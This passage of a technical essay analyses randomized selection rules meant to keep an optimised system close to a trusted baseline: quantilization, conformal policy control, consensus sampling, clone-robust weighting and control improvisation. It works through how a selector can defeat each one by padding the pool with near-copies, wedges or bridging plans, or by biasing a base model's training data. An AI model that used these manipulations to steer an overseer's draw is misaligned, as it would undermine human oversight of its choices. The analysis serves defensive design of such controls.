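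*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses base probabilities to limit how far an optimised system may move away from one that people already consider safe. The method limits each action to β times its probability under the safe system, then scales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. β resembles Taylor's 1/q, but is a weaker limit because of the scaling. Suppose the optimised system picks plan A 99 percent of the time, the safe system picks it 1 percent of the time, and β is 10. The limit cuts plan A's probability to 10 percent, and all other plans together keep at most 1 percent, so scaling raises A's probability back to 91 percent or more.

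The method provides this protection through its choice of β, which it starts at the most cautious value and raises step by step. At each step it estimates the new system's risk from recorded outcomes of the safe system, weighted by how likely the new system would be to act the same way. It stops before a cautious version of that estimate passes the user's limit. In a test that imitated the design of biological molecules, more than 80 percent of an uncontrolled system's proposals soon became infeasible. The method kept that rate under control, and moderate limits led to better designs.

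This method is harder to apply to a pool of verified plans because it needs records in which somebody has noted the harm, and the harms at issue here are ones that the specification's authors missed. Taylor's limit needs no such records, so it is more useful against unknown harms but also much more cautious.

### Weights that copies have to share

The wording problem arises because each new wording adds weight to the pool. A rule can prevent this by giving each class a fixed weight that its members share. If every class in the grid example has a weight of 1 percent, A and its 900 copies each get 1/901 of a percent, and the class still has a 1 percent chance. In a quantilized draw with q = 0.1, a top-scoring class has a 10 percent chance with or without the copies.

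Many cryptocurrencies work this way when they use proof of stake to choose who adds the next batch of transactions to the shared record. A participant's chance is roughly proportional to the coins they have locked up as a stake. Someone with 5 percent of the staked coins has about a 5 percent chance, whether the coins are in one account or a hundred. If every account had the same chance, people would open thousands of accounts to improve their odds.

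Splitting a stake gains nothing because coins are scarce and the system can count them. Plans aren't backed by a scarce resource like coins, so their weight has to come from elsewhere. If each class of near-copies gets one weight, the overseer must still recognise the copies, just as when removing them. A copy mistaken for a new plan gets a full weight of its own, and bridging plans can still cause rivals to be grouped together and share one weight. The advantage over removal is that nobody has to choose which copy to keep.

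The weight could instead be assigned to the companies that submit plans. If five companies each have 20 percent to divide among their entries, submitting more entries doesn't raise a company's total chance, and nobody needs to measure distances between plans. But the friend's company can put its whole 20 percent on plan A, which had only a 1 percent chance in the original pool. It could also set up subsidiaries to claim more weight, so this rule needs a register that identifies companies as reliably as passport numbers identify entrants in the visa lottery.

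The weights for the draw can also come from a base distribution. Its probabilities add up to one, so no selector can increase the total. This works if the weights are summed over all wordings of a plan, or if the draw can fail when it lands outside the pool.

### Why the rule has to come before the pool

Each of these methods is a *weighting rule*, a function that assigns a probability to each entry in any pool. A rule protects the draw only if it is a *committed rule*, meaning that the overseer has published it in full, with all its parameters, before anyone knows the pool. A promise to use "a reasonable cutoff" isn't enough, because the outcome can depend on the exact number.

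Suppose the pool has 100 distinct plans, A ranks first, and the selector may choose q after seeing the pool. A's chance is then 10 percent with q = 0.1, 20 percent with q = 0.05 and 100 percent with q = 0.01. If A ranks 15th, the top tenth excludes it, but q = 0.15 gives it a chance of 6.7 percent. Each of these values of q is easy to defend as a general policy. The selector has the same freedom in setting the distance threshold for near-copies and in choosing the trusted model and the prompt.

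The problem is far worse if the selector already knows the random number when choosing the rule. Five values of q, five distance thresholds, four tie rules and three models make 300 possible rules. If each rule had a 1 percent chance of picking A and their results were independent, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one picked A, and the selector could announce that one. The results of real rules are correlated, so the probability would be lower.

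Committing to a rule also protects an honest overseer from a statistical mistake. Prinster and colleagues consider someone who estimates the risk of several candidate systems and then deploys the most strongly optimised one that looks safe. This favours candidates whose estimates happen to be too low. Suppose 20 rules each have a true risk of 5 percent, and the overseer tests each of them 100 times. The rule with the fewest failures will on average show a risk of about 1.4 percent. Prinster and colleagues deal with this by including the choice in the procedure that the guarantee covers. For a draw among plans, the overseer can likewise commit to a procedure for choosing the parameters, as long as that procedure leaves nothing to anyone's judgment afterwards.

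The commitment must also cover failed draws. If the overseer can cancel a draw for "technical reasons" and repeat it, ten attempts raise a 1 percent chance of drawing a particular plan to 9.6 percent.

Publishing the rule lets a selector design the pool around it. This matters most for rules with a sharp distance threshold, and much less when published seeds generate the pool, because the selector then can't design it.

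### Whether the base distribution deserves trust

Taylor's guarantee is only as good as its base distribution. MIRI acknowledges that the results depend strongly on how people specify that distribution, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted one would come from. The guarantee limits each plan's probability to 1/q times its base probability, so any error in the base probability is multiplied too. If the base distribution gives plan A a probability of 5 percent instead of 1 percent, a quantilized draw with q = 0.1 can pick it half the time without breaking the guarantee.

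Such a fault could be deliberate. A model tends to give more probability to text that resembles what appeared often in its training data, so someone could pad that data instead of the pool. Published seeds wouldn't reveal this, because every sample would be drawn correctly from the biased model. Whoever picks the model could also test several in advance and commit to the one that gives plan A the highest probability. The defence then requires a model that predates the decision, or one chosen by people with no stake in it.

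The theorem also assumes that hidden effects can only be harmful. Suppose plan A hides a harm of 100, while an unusual, low-scoring schedule hides a benefit of 100. Under the base distribution the two cancel out, so the expected loss is zero. The quantilized draw picks A 10 percent of the time and never picks the other schedule, so its expected loss is 10, which is more than any multiple of zero. Carey shows that the guarantee can be extended to hidden benefits with a known upper limit. If both benefits and harms are unlimited, only copying the base distribution exactly has any guarantee.

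Taylor also identified a weakness with repeated use. If the grid uses a new draw every day, harms that add up from day to day stay within ten times the base level. But if a disaster requires plan A to be drawn on ten particular days, each day multiplies its probability by ten, making it ten billion times as likely. It may still be very unlikely, but the original guarantee does little to limit its probability.

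Drawing from a base distribution also limits performance. With q = 0.1, a brilliant plan that has one chance in a million under the base distribution has at most one in 100,000 of being drawn. Some recent theory suggests that a limit of this general kind can still be worthwhile. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising an imperfect stand-in for the true goal, unless the stand-in carries an astronomical amount of information. But a suitably limited agent can use the same stand-in to do better than an agent that ignores it. The limited agent is penalised for moving away from a base distribution, which is uniform over all the policies that would be best without the stand-in. That distribution can also be padded, since a policy with 900 equally good variants has 901 places in it.

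Consensus sampling, a method from Kalai and colleagues, reduces the need to trust any one model. It takes several models and assumes that s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round it picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of the probabilities from all the models. If it accepts no output within a fixed number of rounds, it gives no answer. The risk of a bad output is at most the number of rounds times the average risk of the s safest models.

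Suppose two models follow the operators' distribution, which gives plan A a probability of 1 percent, while a third model always proposes A. Drawing a plan from a model picked at random would produce A 34 percent of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 accepts A only about 3 percent of the times it is drawn, because two of the models give it a low probability. With ten rounds, the method returns A about 2 percent of the time and fails to answer about once in 1,000 attempts.

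Kalai and colleagues tried this on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. Consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number. It gave no answer for 37 percent of the prompts with one round, but always answered with four. The test was small, and the source that hid the numbers was easy to expose because it gave its own images a probability of one.

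*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) builds on this with a version that records acceptance probabilities after failed attempts and uses them to identify models that are unsafe to sample from on a given task.

For written plans, the main obstacle is again the number of wordings. Two honest models may favour the same schedule but write it differently, and then each assigns the other's text a tiny probability. Kalai and colleagues note that even harmless language models may overlap very little on long texts, and then the method rarely returns an answer. They expect more overlap for short, tightly specified outputs such as chemical formulas, so a fixed format for schedules would probably help. A fixed format wouldn't help against a bias that the models share. If all three were trained on the same padded data, they would agree on plan A, and consensus sampling would accept it.

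## Weights computed from the distances between plans

A base distribution supplies weights from outside the pool. If nobody has one they trust, the overseer can compute weights from the distances between plans, giving smaller weights to plans with more close neighbours. If the weights change smoothly with distance, the overseer doesn't need the hard threshold that removing near-copies depends on.

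This method is called *clone-robust weighting*. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) develops it mainly for benchmarks, which are collections of tests for AI models. If several tests in a benchmark are nearly the same, a model that is good at them gets too much credit. The weighting rules apply to any finite set of items with a distance defined between every pair, wherever the items came from, even if an adversary chose them.

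### Five requirements

Berriaud and Wattenhofer set out five axioms that such a rule should satisfy. Each one blocks a way of manipulating the draw:

| Axiom | What it requires of a pool | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Positivity | Every entry has a weight above zero. | Surrounding a rival with copies until it can't win at all |
| Symmetry | If swapping entries leaves all the distances in the pool unchanged, those entries have equal weights. | Favouring an entry for its name, its author or its place in the list |
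| Fairness among near-copies | Two entries that are close enough together have nearly equal weights. | Adding one near-copy that takes almost all of the original's weight |
| Continuity | Moving every entry slightly changes each weight only slightly. | Adjusting a plan by a hair to make its weight jump |
| Locality | A near-copy hardly changes the weights of entries beyond a set distance from the original. | Using copies of A to take weight from unrelated rivals |

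A uniform draw fails only locality, the axiom that matters most against padding. The other axioms give limited protection. Fairness stops a single near-copy from displacing a rival plan, but a selector could still add 900 versions of that rival, each altered slightly in the friend's favour. The original would then keep about 1/901 of the weight they share.

An overseer might want a stronger property than locality, where copying a plan never changes the total weight of its class or the weight of any other plan, however close. Berriaud and Wattenhofer call this class continuity, and they reject it because of this example. Suppose plans A and B are far apart, so by symmetry each has a weight of 1/2. If two versions that are very close together replace A, they share its 1/2, so each has 1/4. If two versions that are far closer still then replace one of these, they share its 1/4, so each has 1/8,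 while the version that wasn't replaced keeps its 1/4.

The three versions can be as close together as we like, yet one has twice the weight of each of the others, which breaks fairness. If the three are equally far from one another, symmetry gives each of them 1/6. A tiny shift in position can therefore move a weight from 1/4 to 1/6, which breaks continuity too.

Locality avoids the contradiction by protecting only plans that are some distance from A. A's copies can still reduce the weight of a competing plan that is close to A but wasn't added as padding.

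Elections have a similar limit. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) proves that if a voting rule follows the majority whenever there are only two candidates, it cannot guarantee that the result will stay the same when one of two almost interchangeable candidates drops out, however small the permitted difference between them. An election has one winner, so at some point a small change has to change the result. A random draw is less constrained because its probabilities can change gradually.

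### Points of space that vote

Berriaud and Wattenhofer's own rule treats plans as points in ordinary space and every location around them as a voter. Choose a radius r. Each location within r of at least one plan has one vote, which it splits equally among all the plans within r. A plan's weight is its share of the total vote:

weight of x = (1/V) ∫ 1/k(z) dz

The integral runs over all locations z within r of plan x, k(z) is the number of plans within r of z, and V is the volume of the whole region that has votes.

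Near-copies have almost the same voters as the original, so they mostly divide votes it already had. Suppose schedules differ only in when one generator starts, r is ten minutes, and A and its only rival start the generator hours apart. Each gets the votes from a 20-minute stretch of start times, so each has a weight of one half. If the selector adds copies of A that start the generator up to a minute later, the stretch for A's class grows to 21 minutes out of a total of 41, which gives the class 51 percent of the weight. The share is the same whether the selector adds one copy that starts a full minute later or a thousand copies spread across that minute.

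The gain can be larger when plans vary in many ways. Copies within distance s of A can increase the volume that counts toward A's class by a factor of at most (1 + s/r)ᵈ, where d is the number of dimensions. With s at 5 percent of r and 100 plans far apart, A's class can reach at most 1.6 percent in ten dimensions and 57 percent in 100. But getting close to 57 percent would take an astronomical number of copies.

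A bigger obstacle is that the rule satisfies the axioms only for straight-line distance. The proof of symmetry uses the fact that moving or rotating a shape in ordinary space doesn't change its volume. If distance is instead the sum of the differences in each direction, two plans can be equally far from a third and still share different amounts of space with it. Total variation distance is such a sum, so the rule doesn't suit it.

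The weights are also hard to compute. The regions around N plans can overlap in up to about 2ᴺ combinations, so Berriaud and Wattenhofer estimate the weights by sampling random locations. Their method needs trillions of samples per plan to guarantee, with 99 percent confidence, that every weight in a pool of 1,000 plans is accurate to within 0.1 percentage points. Fewer samples might be enough in practice, but an error of 0.1 percentage points is already as large as the average weight in such a pool.

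### Giving each plan the space nearest to it

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, use a simpler rule for a different purpose. Developers often train a language model on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. A learning algorithm uses these comparisons to produce a reward function, which gives every answer a score. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard algorithm can change its scores substantially when someone adds a near-copy of an existing answer. Their remedy weights each answer by the fraction of the space of possible answers that falls in its Voronoi cell, the region closer to it than to any other answer in the data.

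Procaccia and colleagues tested this on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". One language model wrote the descriptions and also played three types of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard algorithm, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward, but after they added near-copies, descriptions about art came first. With Voronoi weights, the averages hardly changed. The test covers one prompt with simulated readers, and they say it doesn't show how common such copies are in practice.

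In one of their examples, three answers sit at corners of a square with sides of length 1. The answers at (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have a weight of 0.375, and the one at (1, 0) has 0.25. Adding a near-copy of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1) gives the two a combined weight of 0.42, not much more than the original had alone, but the near-copy has 0.395 of this and the original only 0.025.

The uneven split does little harm to a reward function, because near-copies get similar scores. But in a draw among plans, a selector could use it to replace a rival plan with a slightly altered version. One addition cuts the original's weight to a fifteenth of what it was, while the same cut would take 14 additions under a rule that splits weight equally.

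Berriaud and Wattenhofer point out that the rule violates fairness, and that the weights jump when a near-copy becomes an exact one. As the newcomer moves towards (1, 1), the original's weight shrinks towards zero. When the two coincide, the rule splits their region evenly between them, and the original's weight jumps to 0.1875. The rule seems to satisfy locality.

The weights also depend on where the space of possible plans ends. Suppose ten plans sit at positions 1 to 10 on a line that runs from 0.5 to 10.5, so each has a weight of 10 percent. If someone extends the line to 20.5, the plan at position 10 becomes the nearest plan to the whole added stretch, and its weight rises to 55 percent. Procaccia and colleagues got similar results in the Paris test with several choices of space, but no selector was trying to exploit the choice.

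### Linking plans at every distance

Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, give a construction that works with any distance. They have social media in mind, where an influence campaign can post thousands of variations on one claim to make it look popular. Their construction needs only the distances between entries, so the space around the entries plays no part. For a pool of plans, it has four steps:

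1. Choose a radius r and link every two plans whose distance is at most r.
2. Put two plans in the same *bundle* if they link to each other and to exactly the same other plans.
3. Give every bundle the same weight, and split it equally among the bundle's members.
4. Repeat this for every radius from 0 up to a limit a, and average the weights.

In the simplest version, which the figures below use unless they state otherwise, every radius counts equally in the average.

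Suppose the pool contains A, a copy of A at distance 1 from it, a rival B at distance 4 from both, and a rival C more than 10 away from everything. With a = 10, the links change only at radii 1 and 4:

| Radius | Bundles | A and its copy | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Four single plans | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 to 4 | A with its copy; B; C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 to 10 | A with its copy and B; C | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
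| Average | | 35% | 22.5% | 42.5% |

Without the copy, A and B would each have 28.3 percent and C would have 43.3 percent. Because of locality, the copy raises A's share mostly by reducing that of B, which is within the limit a, while C loses less than one percentage point.

Averaging over radii makes the weights change smoothly. At any single radius, a tiny movement can create or break a link and change the bundles, but only for a narrow range of radii, so the average hardly changes. Berriaud and colleagues prove that the result satisfies all five axioms. It is also practical to compute, because the links change only when the radius r passes one of the distances between two plans, and a pool of 1,000 entries has at most 499,500 such distances.

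The rule also resists bridging plans. Plans share a bundle only if their links are identical, and a plan halfway between two rivals links to both without making their links identical. If a equals the old threshold t, each of the 445 bridging plans in the earlier attack gets its own bundle, and A's chance falls from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent.

### A bound that doesn't depend on the number of copies

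The main guarantee against padding is a corollary of this construction. Let n be the number of plans in the pool before the selector adds copies, all of which lie within the spread s of plan A. After that, the share of A's class is at most

(total weight that plans closer than a to A, including A itself, had before) + 2n²s/a

The number of copies doesn't appear in it. The first term accounts for the weight that copies of A can take from near neighbours, as they did from B. The second covers the radii at which the copies don't yet form a single bundle.

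Berriaud and colleagues illustrate this with artificial news feeds, in which each post is a point on a plane. One feed has 26 posts, six of which form a cluster of similar posts from independent users. An attacker adds 20 variants within 0.05a of a target post. If every post has the same chance of appearing, the target and its variants get 21 of 46 places, or nearly half. The clone-robust weights reduce their share to about that of a few independent posts. But the weights also reduce the share of the six independent users, because they depend only on how close the posts are to each other.

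Berriaud and colleagues then varied the size of the campaign in 40 random feeds of 30 posts. With equal chances, the campaign's share approached 100 percent as it grew. With clone-robust weights, it levelled off at a value roughly proportional to s/a. They describe these experiments as merely illustrative, but the theory predicts this levelling off.

The bound is far too loose for the grid example. With 100 plans and s/a = 0.05, its second term is 1,000, which tells us nothing because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require a spread of a/200,000.

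The proof allows for a separate worst case for each rival, but at any one radius the rivals together can't lose more than the total weight. Counting the loss once for the whole pool therefore reduces the second term to 2ns/a. That is still 10 in this example, so the general guarantee remains vacuous.

### What padding buys when the plans are far apart

We can get a much better figure if every rival is more than a distance a from all the other rivals and from A and its copies. Each copy is within s of A, so any two copies are at most 2s apart. For radii between 2s and a, A and its copies all link to one another and to nothing else. They form one bundle out of n, with a weight of 1/n.

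For radii below 2s, the worst case is that every copy has its own bundle. A's class then has 1 + m of the n + m bundles, as in a uniform draw. Radii below 2s make up a fraction 2s/a of the average, so the share of A's class is at most

(2s/a)(1 + m)/(n + m) + (1 − 2s/a)/n

With 100 distinct plans, 900 copies and s/a = 0.05, the weighted draw picks A's class with probability 0.1 × 0.901 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 9.9 percent. An unweighted draw would pick it 90.1 percent of the time. The weighted probability stays below 10.9 percent however many copies the selector adds.

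That is a large improvement but still about ten times A's fair chance. To keep A's class from doubling its 1 percent, s/a has to be about 0.005 or less, or in general about 1/(2n) or less. The distance between rivals also has to exceed a, so in a pool of 100 they must be at least about 200 times as far from one another as the copies are from A.

Removing near-copies needs much less separation than clone-robust weights do. With a spread of 0.02 and distinct plans at least 0.3 apart, removal brought A back to exactly 1 percent. Clone-robust weights leave A's class with up to 14 percent after 900 copies when the parameter *a* is just under 0.28, the shortest possible distance from a copy to a rival. Removal is therefore the better defence if the overseer knows of a clear gap between copies and rivals.

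### When the draw also selects on the score

If a quantilized draw uses these weights as its base distribution, and A's class has the top score and a weight below q, the chance of drawing a plan from that class is its weight divided by q. With q = 0.1, any weight the class has gained from padding raises that chance by ten times as much.

The table assumes 100 distinct plans, far apart, and shows the worst case for each number of copies.

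| Copies of A | Weight, s/a = 0.05 | Chance with q = 0.1 | Weight, s/a = 0.005 | Chance with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 19% | 1.1% | 11% |
| 100 | 6% | 59.5% | 1.5% | 15% |
| 900 | 9.9% | 99% | 1.9% | 19% |

Without the weights, ten copies were enough to make A certain to win. With s/a = 0.05 it takes 1,000, which is a real obstacle only if each proof is hard to produce. A ratio of 0.005 protects much better, because A's chance stays below 20 percent however many copies are added.

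In a satisficing draw, copies can bias the result much more if the overseer computes the weights before discarding the low scorers than if it computes them afterward. Suppose only five of the 100 distinct plans reach the threshold, including A, and the selector adds 900 copies of A with s/a = 0.05. If the overseer weights the whole pool first, A's class gets 9.9 percent of the weight and each of its four remaining rivals gets 0.9 percent, so A's class is drawn 73 percent of the time. If the overseer discards the low scorers first, A's class is drawn 28 percent of the time, not far above the original 20 percent. Weighting first favors A because most of the weight assigned to honest plans is then discarded with the plans below the threshold.

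This remedy doesn't work for a quantilized draw. If the overseer first ranked the padded pool of 1,000 entries and kept the best 100, all 100 would be versions of A, and no weighting could give the rival plans any chance of being drawn.

### Plans that pull the copies apart

All these figures assume that nothing else in the pool lies near the copies, but a selector can add plans that do.

Berriaud and colleagues found the underlying problem while trying to explain the weights. They argue that someone whose post loses visibility should be able to find out which other posts caused the loss. For the ball-based rule, they measure this by how many votes one entry would gain if the voters ignored another. They looked for a similar measure based on removing an entry from the linked pool, but for every rule of this kind that satisfies symmetry and locality, there is a pool in which adding one entry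 raises the weight of another.

For example, suppose that at some radius A and a rival link to each other, and three other plans have no links. The pool has four bundles, and A gets half of one bundle's weight, or 1/8. Now add a plan, which we can call a *wedge*, that links to the rival but not to A. A and the rival no longer have identical links, so A, the rival and the wedge each form their own bundle. The pool now has six bundles, and A's weight rises to 1/6.

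Wedges can also separate A's copies from one another, so that each gets a full bundle. Suppose the selector can safely move each of the schedule's ten generators by up to three minutes, the distance between two schedules is the largest change in any single start time, and a is three minutes. The selector makes 1,024 copies by starting each generator nine seconds early or late, in every combination. The spread is nine seconds, so s/a is 0.05, and without wedges A and its copies together have about 10 percent.

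The selector then adds 90 wedges. Each is plan A with just one generator moved later, by 27, 45, 63 and so on up to 171 seconds. For example, the wedge that delays the first generator by 99 seconds is 90 seconds from every copy that starts this generator late and 108 seconds from every copy that starts it early, so at any radius from 90 up to 108 seconds it links to the late copies but not to the early ones. The other nine generators have wedges with the same delay, and together the ten wedges give each of the 1,024 copies a different set of links. The other delays do the same at other radii, from 18 up to 180 seconds. Below 18 seconds, the copies don't link to one another anyway.

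Every copy therefore has its own bundle at every radius. Even if each wedge and each of the 99 rivals also has its own bundle, A's class gets at least 84 percent of the weight. If that class has the top score, a quantilized draw with q = 0.1 is certain to pick it. The wedges have to pass verification, but they don't have to help the friend.

This is consistent with the corollary, which depends on the number of other plans in the pool and on how much weight lies near A. It also shows that the factor n in the bound is not merely conservative. Doubling a would protect the pool only until the selector roughly doubled the number of wedges, provided wedges with longer delays also pass verification.

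The ball-based rule doesn't have this weakness. Berriaud and colleagues show that removing an entry under it raises the weights of all the others, so adding an entry can only lower the existing weights. An overseer who can describe plans with straight-line distances may therefore prefer this rule, despite the work of estimating the votes.

### Choosing the distance and the limit

The construction leaves both the distance and the limit a to whoever runs the draw. Berriaud and colleagues say that people should choose the distance openly and agree on it, because it determines what counts as a copy, which on a news site can affect who earns money. They suggest setting a by estimating how far a variant can stray from the original before it stops serving the campaign, and then choosing the value that makes the bound smallest. For a pool of plans, that means estimating how much of A the selector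 could change and still enrich the friend. The selector knows this better than the overseer does and has no reason to report it truthfully.

If the limit is too small, the copies can spread beyond it. The earlier chain has 3,601 schedules, each starting one second after the previous one. If the limit a is 60 seconds, no two schedules in the chain have the same links at any radius. Each therefore gets its own bundle, so the chain has 97 percent of the weight against 99 rivals. A hard threshold kept this chain to 38 percent or less, so gradual weights can do worse than a hard threshold against a long, dense chain.

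Setting the limit a too high takes weight from legitimate plans. Suppose 90 of A's 99 rivals are sensible variations on one approach, each 0.5a from the others, while A and the other nine rivals are more than a from every other plan. At radii below 0.5a, the pool has 100 bundles and A has a 1 percent chance. At larger radii, the 90 variations form one bundle, so there are 11 bundles and A has a 9.1 percent chance. Averaged over all radii up to a, A's chance is 5 percent, although nobody has added a copy. If A also has the top score, a quantilized draw with q = 0.1 picks it half the time. Someone who wants A to win could get this result just by arguing for a large a.

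The overseer can also give larger radii more importance in the average, for example in proportion to r. Radii below 2s then make up (2s/a)² of the average, which is 1 percent at s/a = 0.05. In a pool of plans that are far apart, with no wedges, 900 copies then give A's class a 1.9 percent chance instead of 9.9 percent. The drawback is that the 90 similar rivals are grouped together for more of the average, which raises A's chance without any copies from 5 to 7 percent. Putting nearly all the importance on radii close to a would make the rule behave much like a hard threshold again.

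The overseer has to commit to all these settings before seeing the pool, for the same reasons as with any other weighting rule. The settings also need testing on real data, which Berriaud and colleagues leave for future work. They suggest measuring both how far the weights suppress a campaign and how much they harm genuine contributors. For verified plans, such a test would need pools in which somebody already knows which similar plans came from a selector and which came from competent people who independently reached the same answer.

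## Caps on what the pool may contain

Removing near-copies and using clone-robust weights are both meant to correct a pool after the selector has padded it. The overseer can also set limits in advance on what the pool or the draw may look like, and refuse to hold a draw that breaks them.

An *entry cap* limits how many entries may come from one class or one source. If no class may have more than five entries, the selector can add only four copies of plan A. In the grid example, A's class then has 5 of 104 entries, or 4.8 percent. The same cap is much less effective when few plans qualify. In a satisficing draw with only five distinct qualifying plans, A's class would have five of the nine entries, or 56 percent. A cap per source works much like giving each company a fixed weight, and the friend's company can again fill its allowance with versions of A.

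A *share cap* limits the probability that the draw picks a member of any one class. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one can undo the cap, as it can with the limit in conformal policy control. With 900 copies and a cap of 5 percent, rescaling would raise the share of A's class from 5 percent to 34 percent. To preserve the cap, the surplus must go only to the other plans, which gives each of the 99 rivals about 0.96 percent.

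A *minimum* requires the pool to contain at least a set number of classes, which makes it harder to leave rivals out. Without one, dropping 98 of the 99 rivals gave A an even chance. Even with a minimum, the selector can still swap rivals. If A ranks 15th and the draw is from the top tenth, the selector can replace the 14 better plans with 14 poor ones. The pool still has 100 classes, and A's chance rises from zero to 10 percent. To prevent this, the rule also has to cover which plans get in, for instance by admitting every verified plan that an outsider submits.

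### Limits on single outputs

*Control improvisation*, which began as a way to improvise music by computer, is a method for building systems that must behave randomly and still obey rules. It uses three kinds of rule. One is a limit like ρ, which Fremont and Seshia put on the probability of any single route for their patrol drone. A *hard constraint* must always hold, and a *soft constraint* must hold with at least a given probability. The drone's soft constraint is that, at least three quarters of the time, it visits none of its four targets twice.

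Gittis and colleagues replace the soft constraint with a limit on the average cost of the outputs, such as the time a route takes. They point out that under a cost threshold of 5, a route costing 6 would count the same as one costing 100,000.

To get the lowest average cost that the limit ρ allows, the designer gives probability ρ to the lowest-cost output, then to the next lowest, and so on until no probability is left. If 1/ρ is a whole number, this is a uniform draw from the best 1/ρ entries. It resembles a quantilized draw from a finite pool, except that the number of places doesn't grow with the pool. With ρ at 10 percent there are always ten places, so adding filler doesn't create more, and a favoured plan ranked 15th can't be drawn however many copies it has.

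If A ranks first, nine copies are enough to fill all ten places, because a class with k members can have a total probability of up to kρ.

Measuring randomness differently doesn't prevent padding. *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Junges and colleagues, 2021) replaces the limit on each output's probability with a minimum entropy, which measures how surprising the system's choices are on average. For a uniform draw, this entropy equals the min-entropy over entries, and adding copies only increases it, so a padded pool meets any minimum that the original pool met.

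A limit of ρ also requires at least 1/ρ different outputs. Fremont and Seshia show that if the system has to react to events, counting outputs can make a limit look achievable when it isn't. In their example, two players take turns raising a counter by one, lowering it by one or leaving it alone. The game lasts four moves, and the first player must keep the counter between −2 and 2 throughout. Of the 81 possible sequences of moves, 69 obey the rule, but a hostile opponent can restrict the first player to four of those, so no limit below 25 percent is achievable. A pool of grid schedules could have the same problem if the schedules differ only in how they respond to a storm, because they would all do the same thing on a calm day.

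### Limits on labels

The labelled version of control improvisation was designed for cases like the robot that nearly always entered the larger of two rooms. Every plan gets one label from a finite list, and the designer sets two pairs of limits:

λ ≤ probability of each label ≤ u

α ≤ probability of each plan, given its label ≤ β

The upper limit on labels can only be met if there are enough of them. If there are K labels, their probabilities add up to one and none is above u, so 1 ≤ Ku, which means

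K ≥ 1/u

A limit of 5 percent therefore requires at least 20 labels, because the probabilities of 19 labels could add up to at most 95 percent. Similarly, the lower limit λ allows at most 1/λ labels, and each label must contain between 1/β and 1/α plans.

Gittis and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient if the lowest-cost draw within the probability limits also meets the cost limit. They construct that draw in two stages. First, within each label, every plan gets the minimum probability α, and the rest goes to the lowest-cost plans, up to β each. Then every label gets the minimum λ, and the rest goes to the labels with the lowest average cost, up to u each.

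Their small example uses the seven three-digit binary strings that contain at least one 1. The cost of a string is its value as a binary number, and its label indicates whether it has an odd or even number of 1s. Each string must receive between 0.1 and 0.5 of the total probability assigned to its label.

| Label | Strings, cheapest first | Probability within the label | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
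| Odd number of ones | 001, 010, 100, 111 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Even number of ones | 011, 101, 110 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 4.1 |

If each label needs a probability of at least 0.2, giving the lower-cost label 0.8 and the other 0.2 yields the lowest possible average cost, 2.58.

Limits on labels alone aren't enough. Gittis and colleagues describe a case with two labels, each containing one low-cost plan and 1,000 higher-cost ones. Tossing a coin between the two low-cost plans gives each label the required probability of one half, but the other 2,000 plans can never be drawn. One remedy is to set β low. Another is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that meet the label and cost limits, so the designer doesn't have to set α and β for every label.

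For a pool of verified plans, the labels could be the classes themselves, which makes u a share cap, but the overseer would still have to recognise the near-copies. Broader labels, such as which type of power station supplies the most electricity, are easier to apply because the world model can output them for each plan without comparing pairs.

### A delivery robot with three charging stations

Gittis and colleagues tested their method on a delivery robot that crosses a map of 6 by 6 squares. The robot must start and finish in set places, visit every delivery point, avoid impassable squares and recharge at one of three stations. Each square takes a certain time to cross, and a route's cost is the total time. An attacker who wanted to strike while the robot recharges would want to know which station it will use, so the station is the label. The map has around ten million valid routes.

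Without labels, the robot always recharged at the station near the main road, because those routes had the lowest cost. No single route could have a probability above 0.001 percent, so the exact route was still very hard to guess. When each station had to be used with a probability between 0.3 and 0.4 and the method maximised entropy, the routes spread almost evenly over all three stations. The average cost rose from 8.7 to 21.4.

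The labels don't account for all of that increase. The unlabelled version minimised cost, whereas the labelled one maximised randomness and only had to keep the average cost below 30. A labelled version that minimised cost might have had a much lower cost.

On a machine with 64 processor cores, the exact method took about seven and a half hours to compute the draw with labels and nine hours without them. An approximate method took 20 to 24 minutes. On a 7 by 7 map with about a billion routes, the exact method didn't finish within 24 hours, while the approximate one took about 39 minutes in one setting. Neither finished on an 8 by 8 map.

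Even at its tightest setting, the approximate method guarantees only that no single route has a probability above 0.1 percent, which is 100 times the intended limit. It doesn't loosen the limits on labels, which matter more against padding.

The computation is hard because the method draws from every valid route without anyone listing them. Nobody selects the routes, so nobody can add one or leave one out. The same calculation is easy with a supplied list of 1,000 plans, but whoever writes the list can pad it.

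### A version under every label

Limiting each label's share of the probability doesn't stop a selector who can write versions of the favoured schedule, A, under every label. Suppose grid schedules are labelled by which of three power stations starts first in the morning, and each label gets a third of the probability. The friend's profit depends only on who supplies power in the evening, so the selector can write versions of A that start with each station. If each label has 33 rival schedules and the selector adds 300 versions of A to each, the chance of drawing a version of A is about 90 percent, whichever label is drawn.

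Far fewer copies are enough if the draw favours high scores. With β at 10 percent, the ten best plans under each label receive all of that label's probability. If versions of A have the best scores under every label, 30 of them, ten under each label, receive all the probability in the draw. Each label still has a third of the total, and no plan has a probability above 3.3 percent, so the draw meets every limit.

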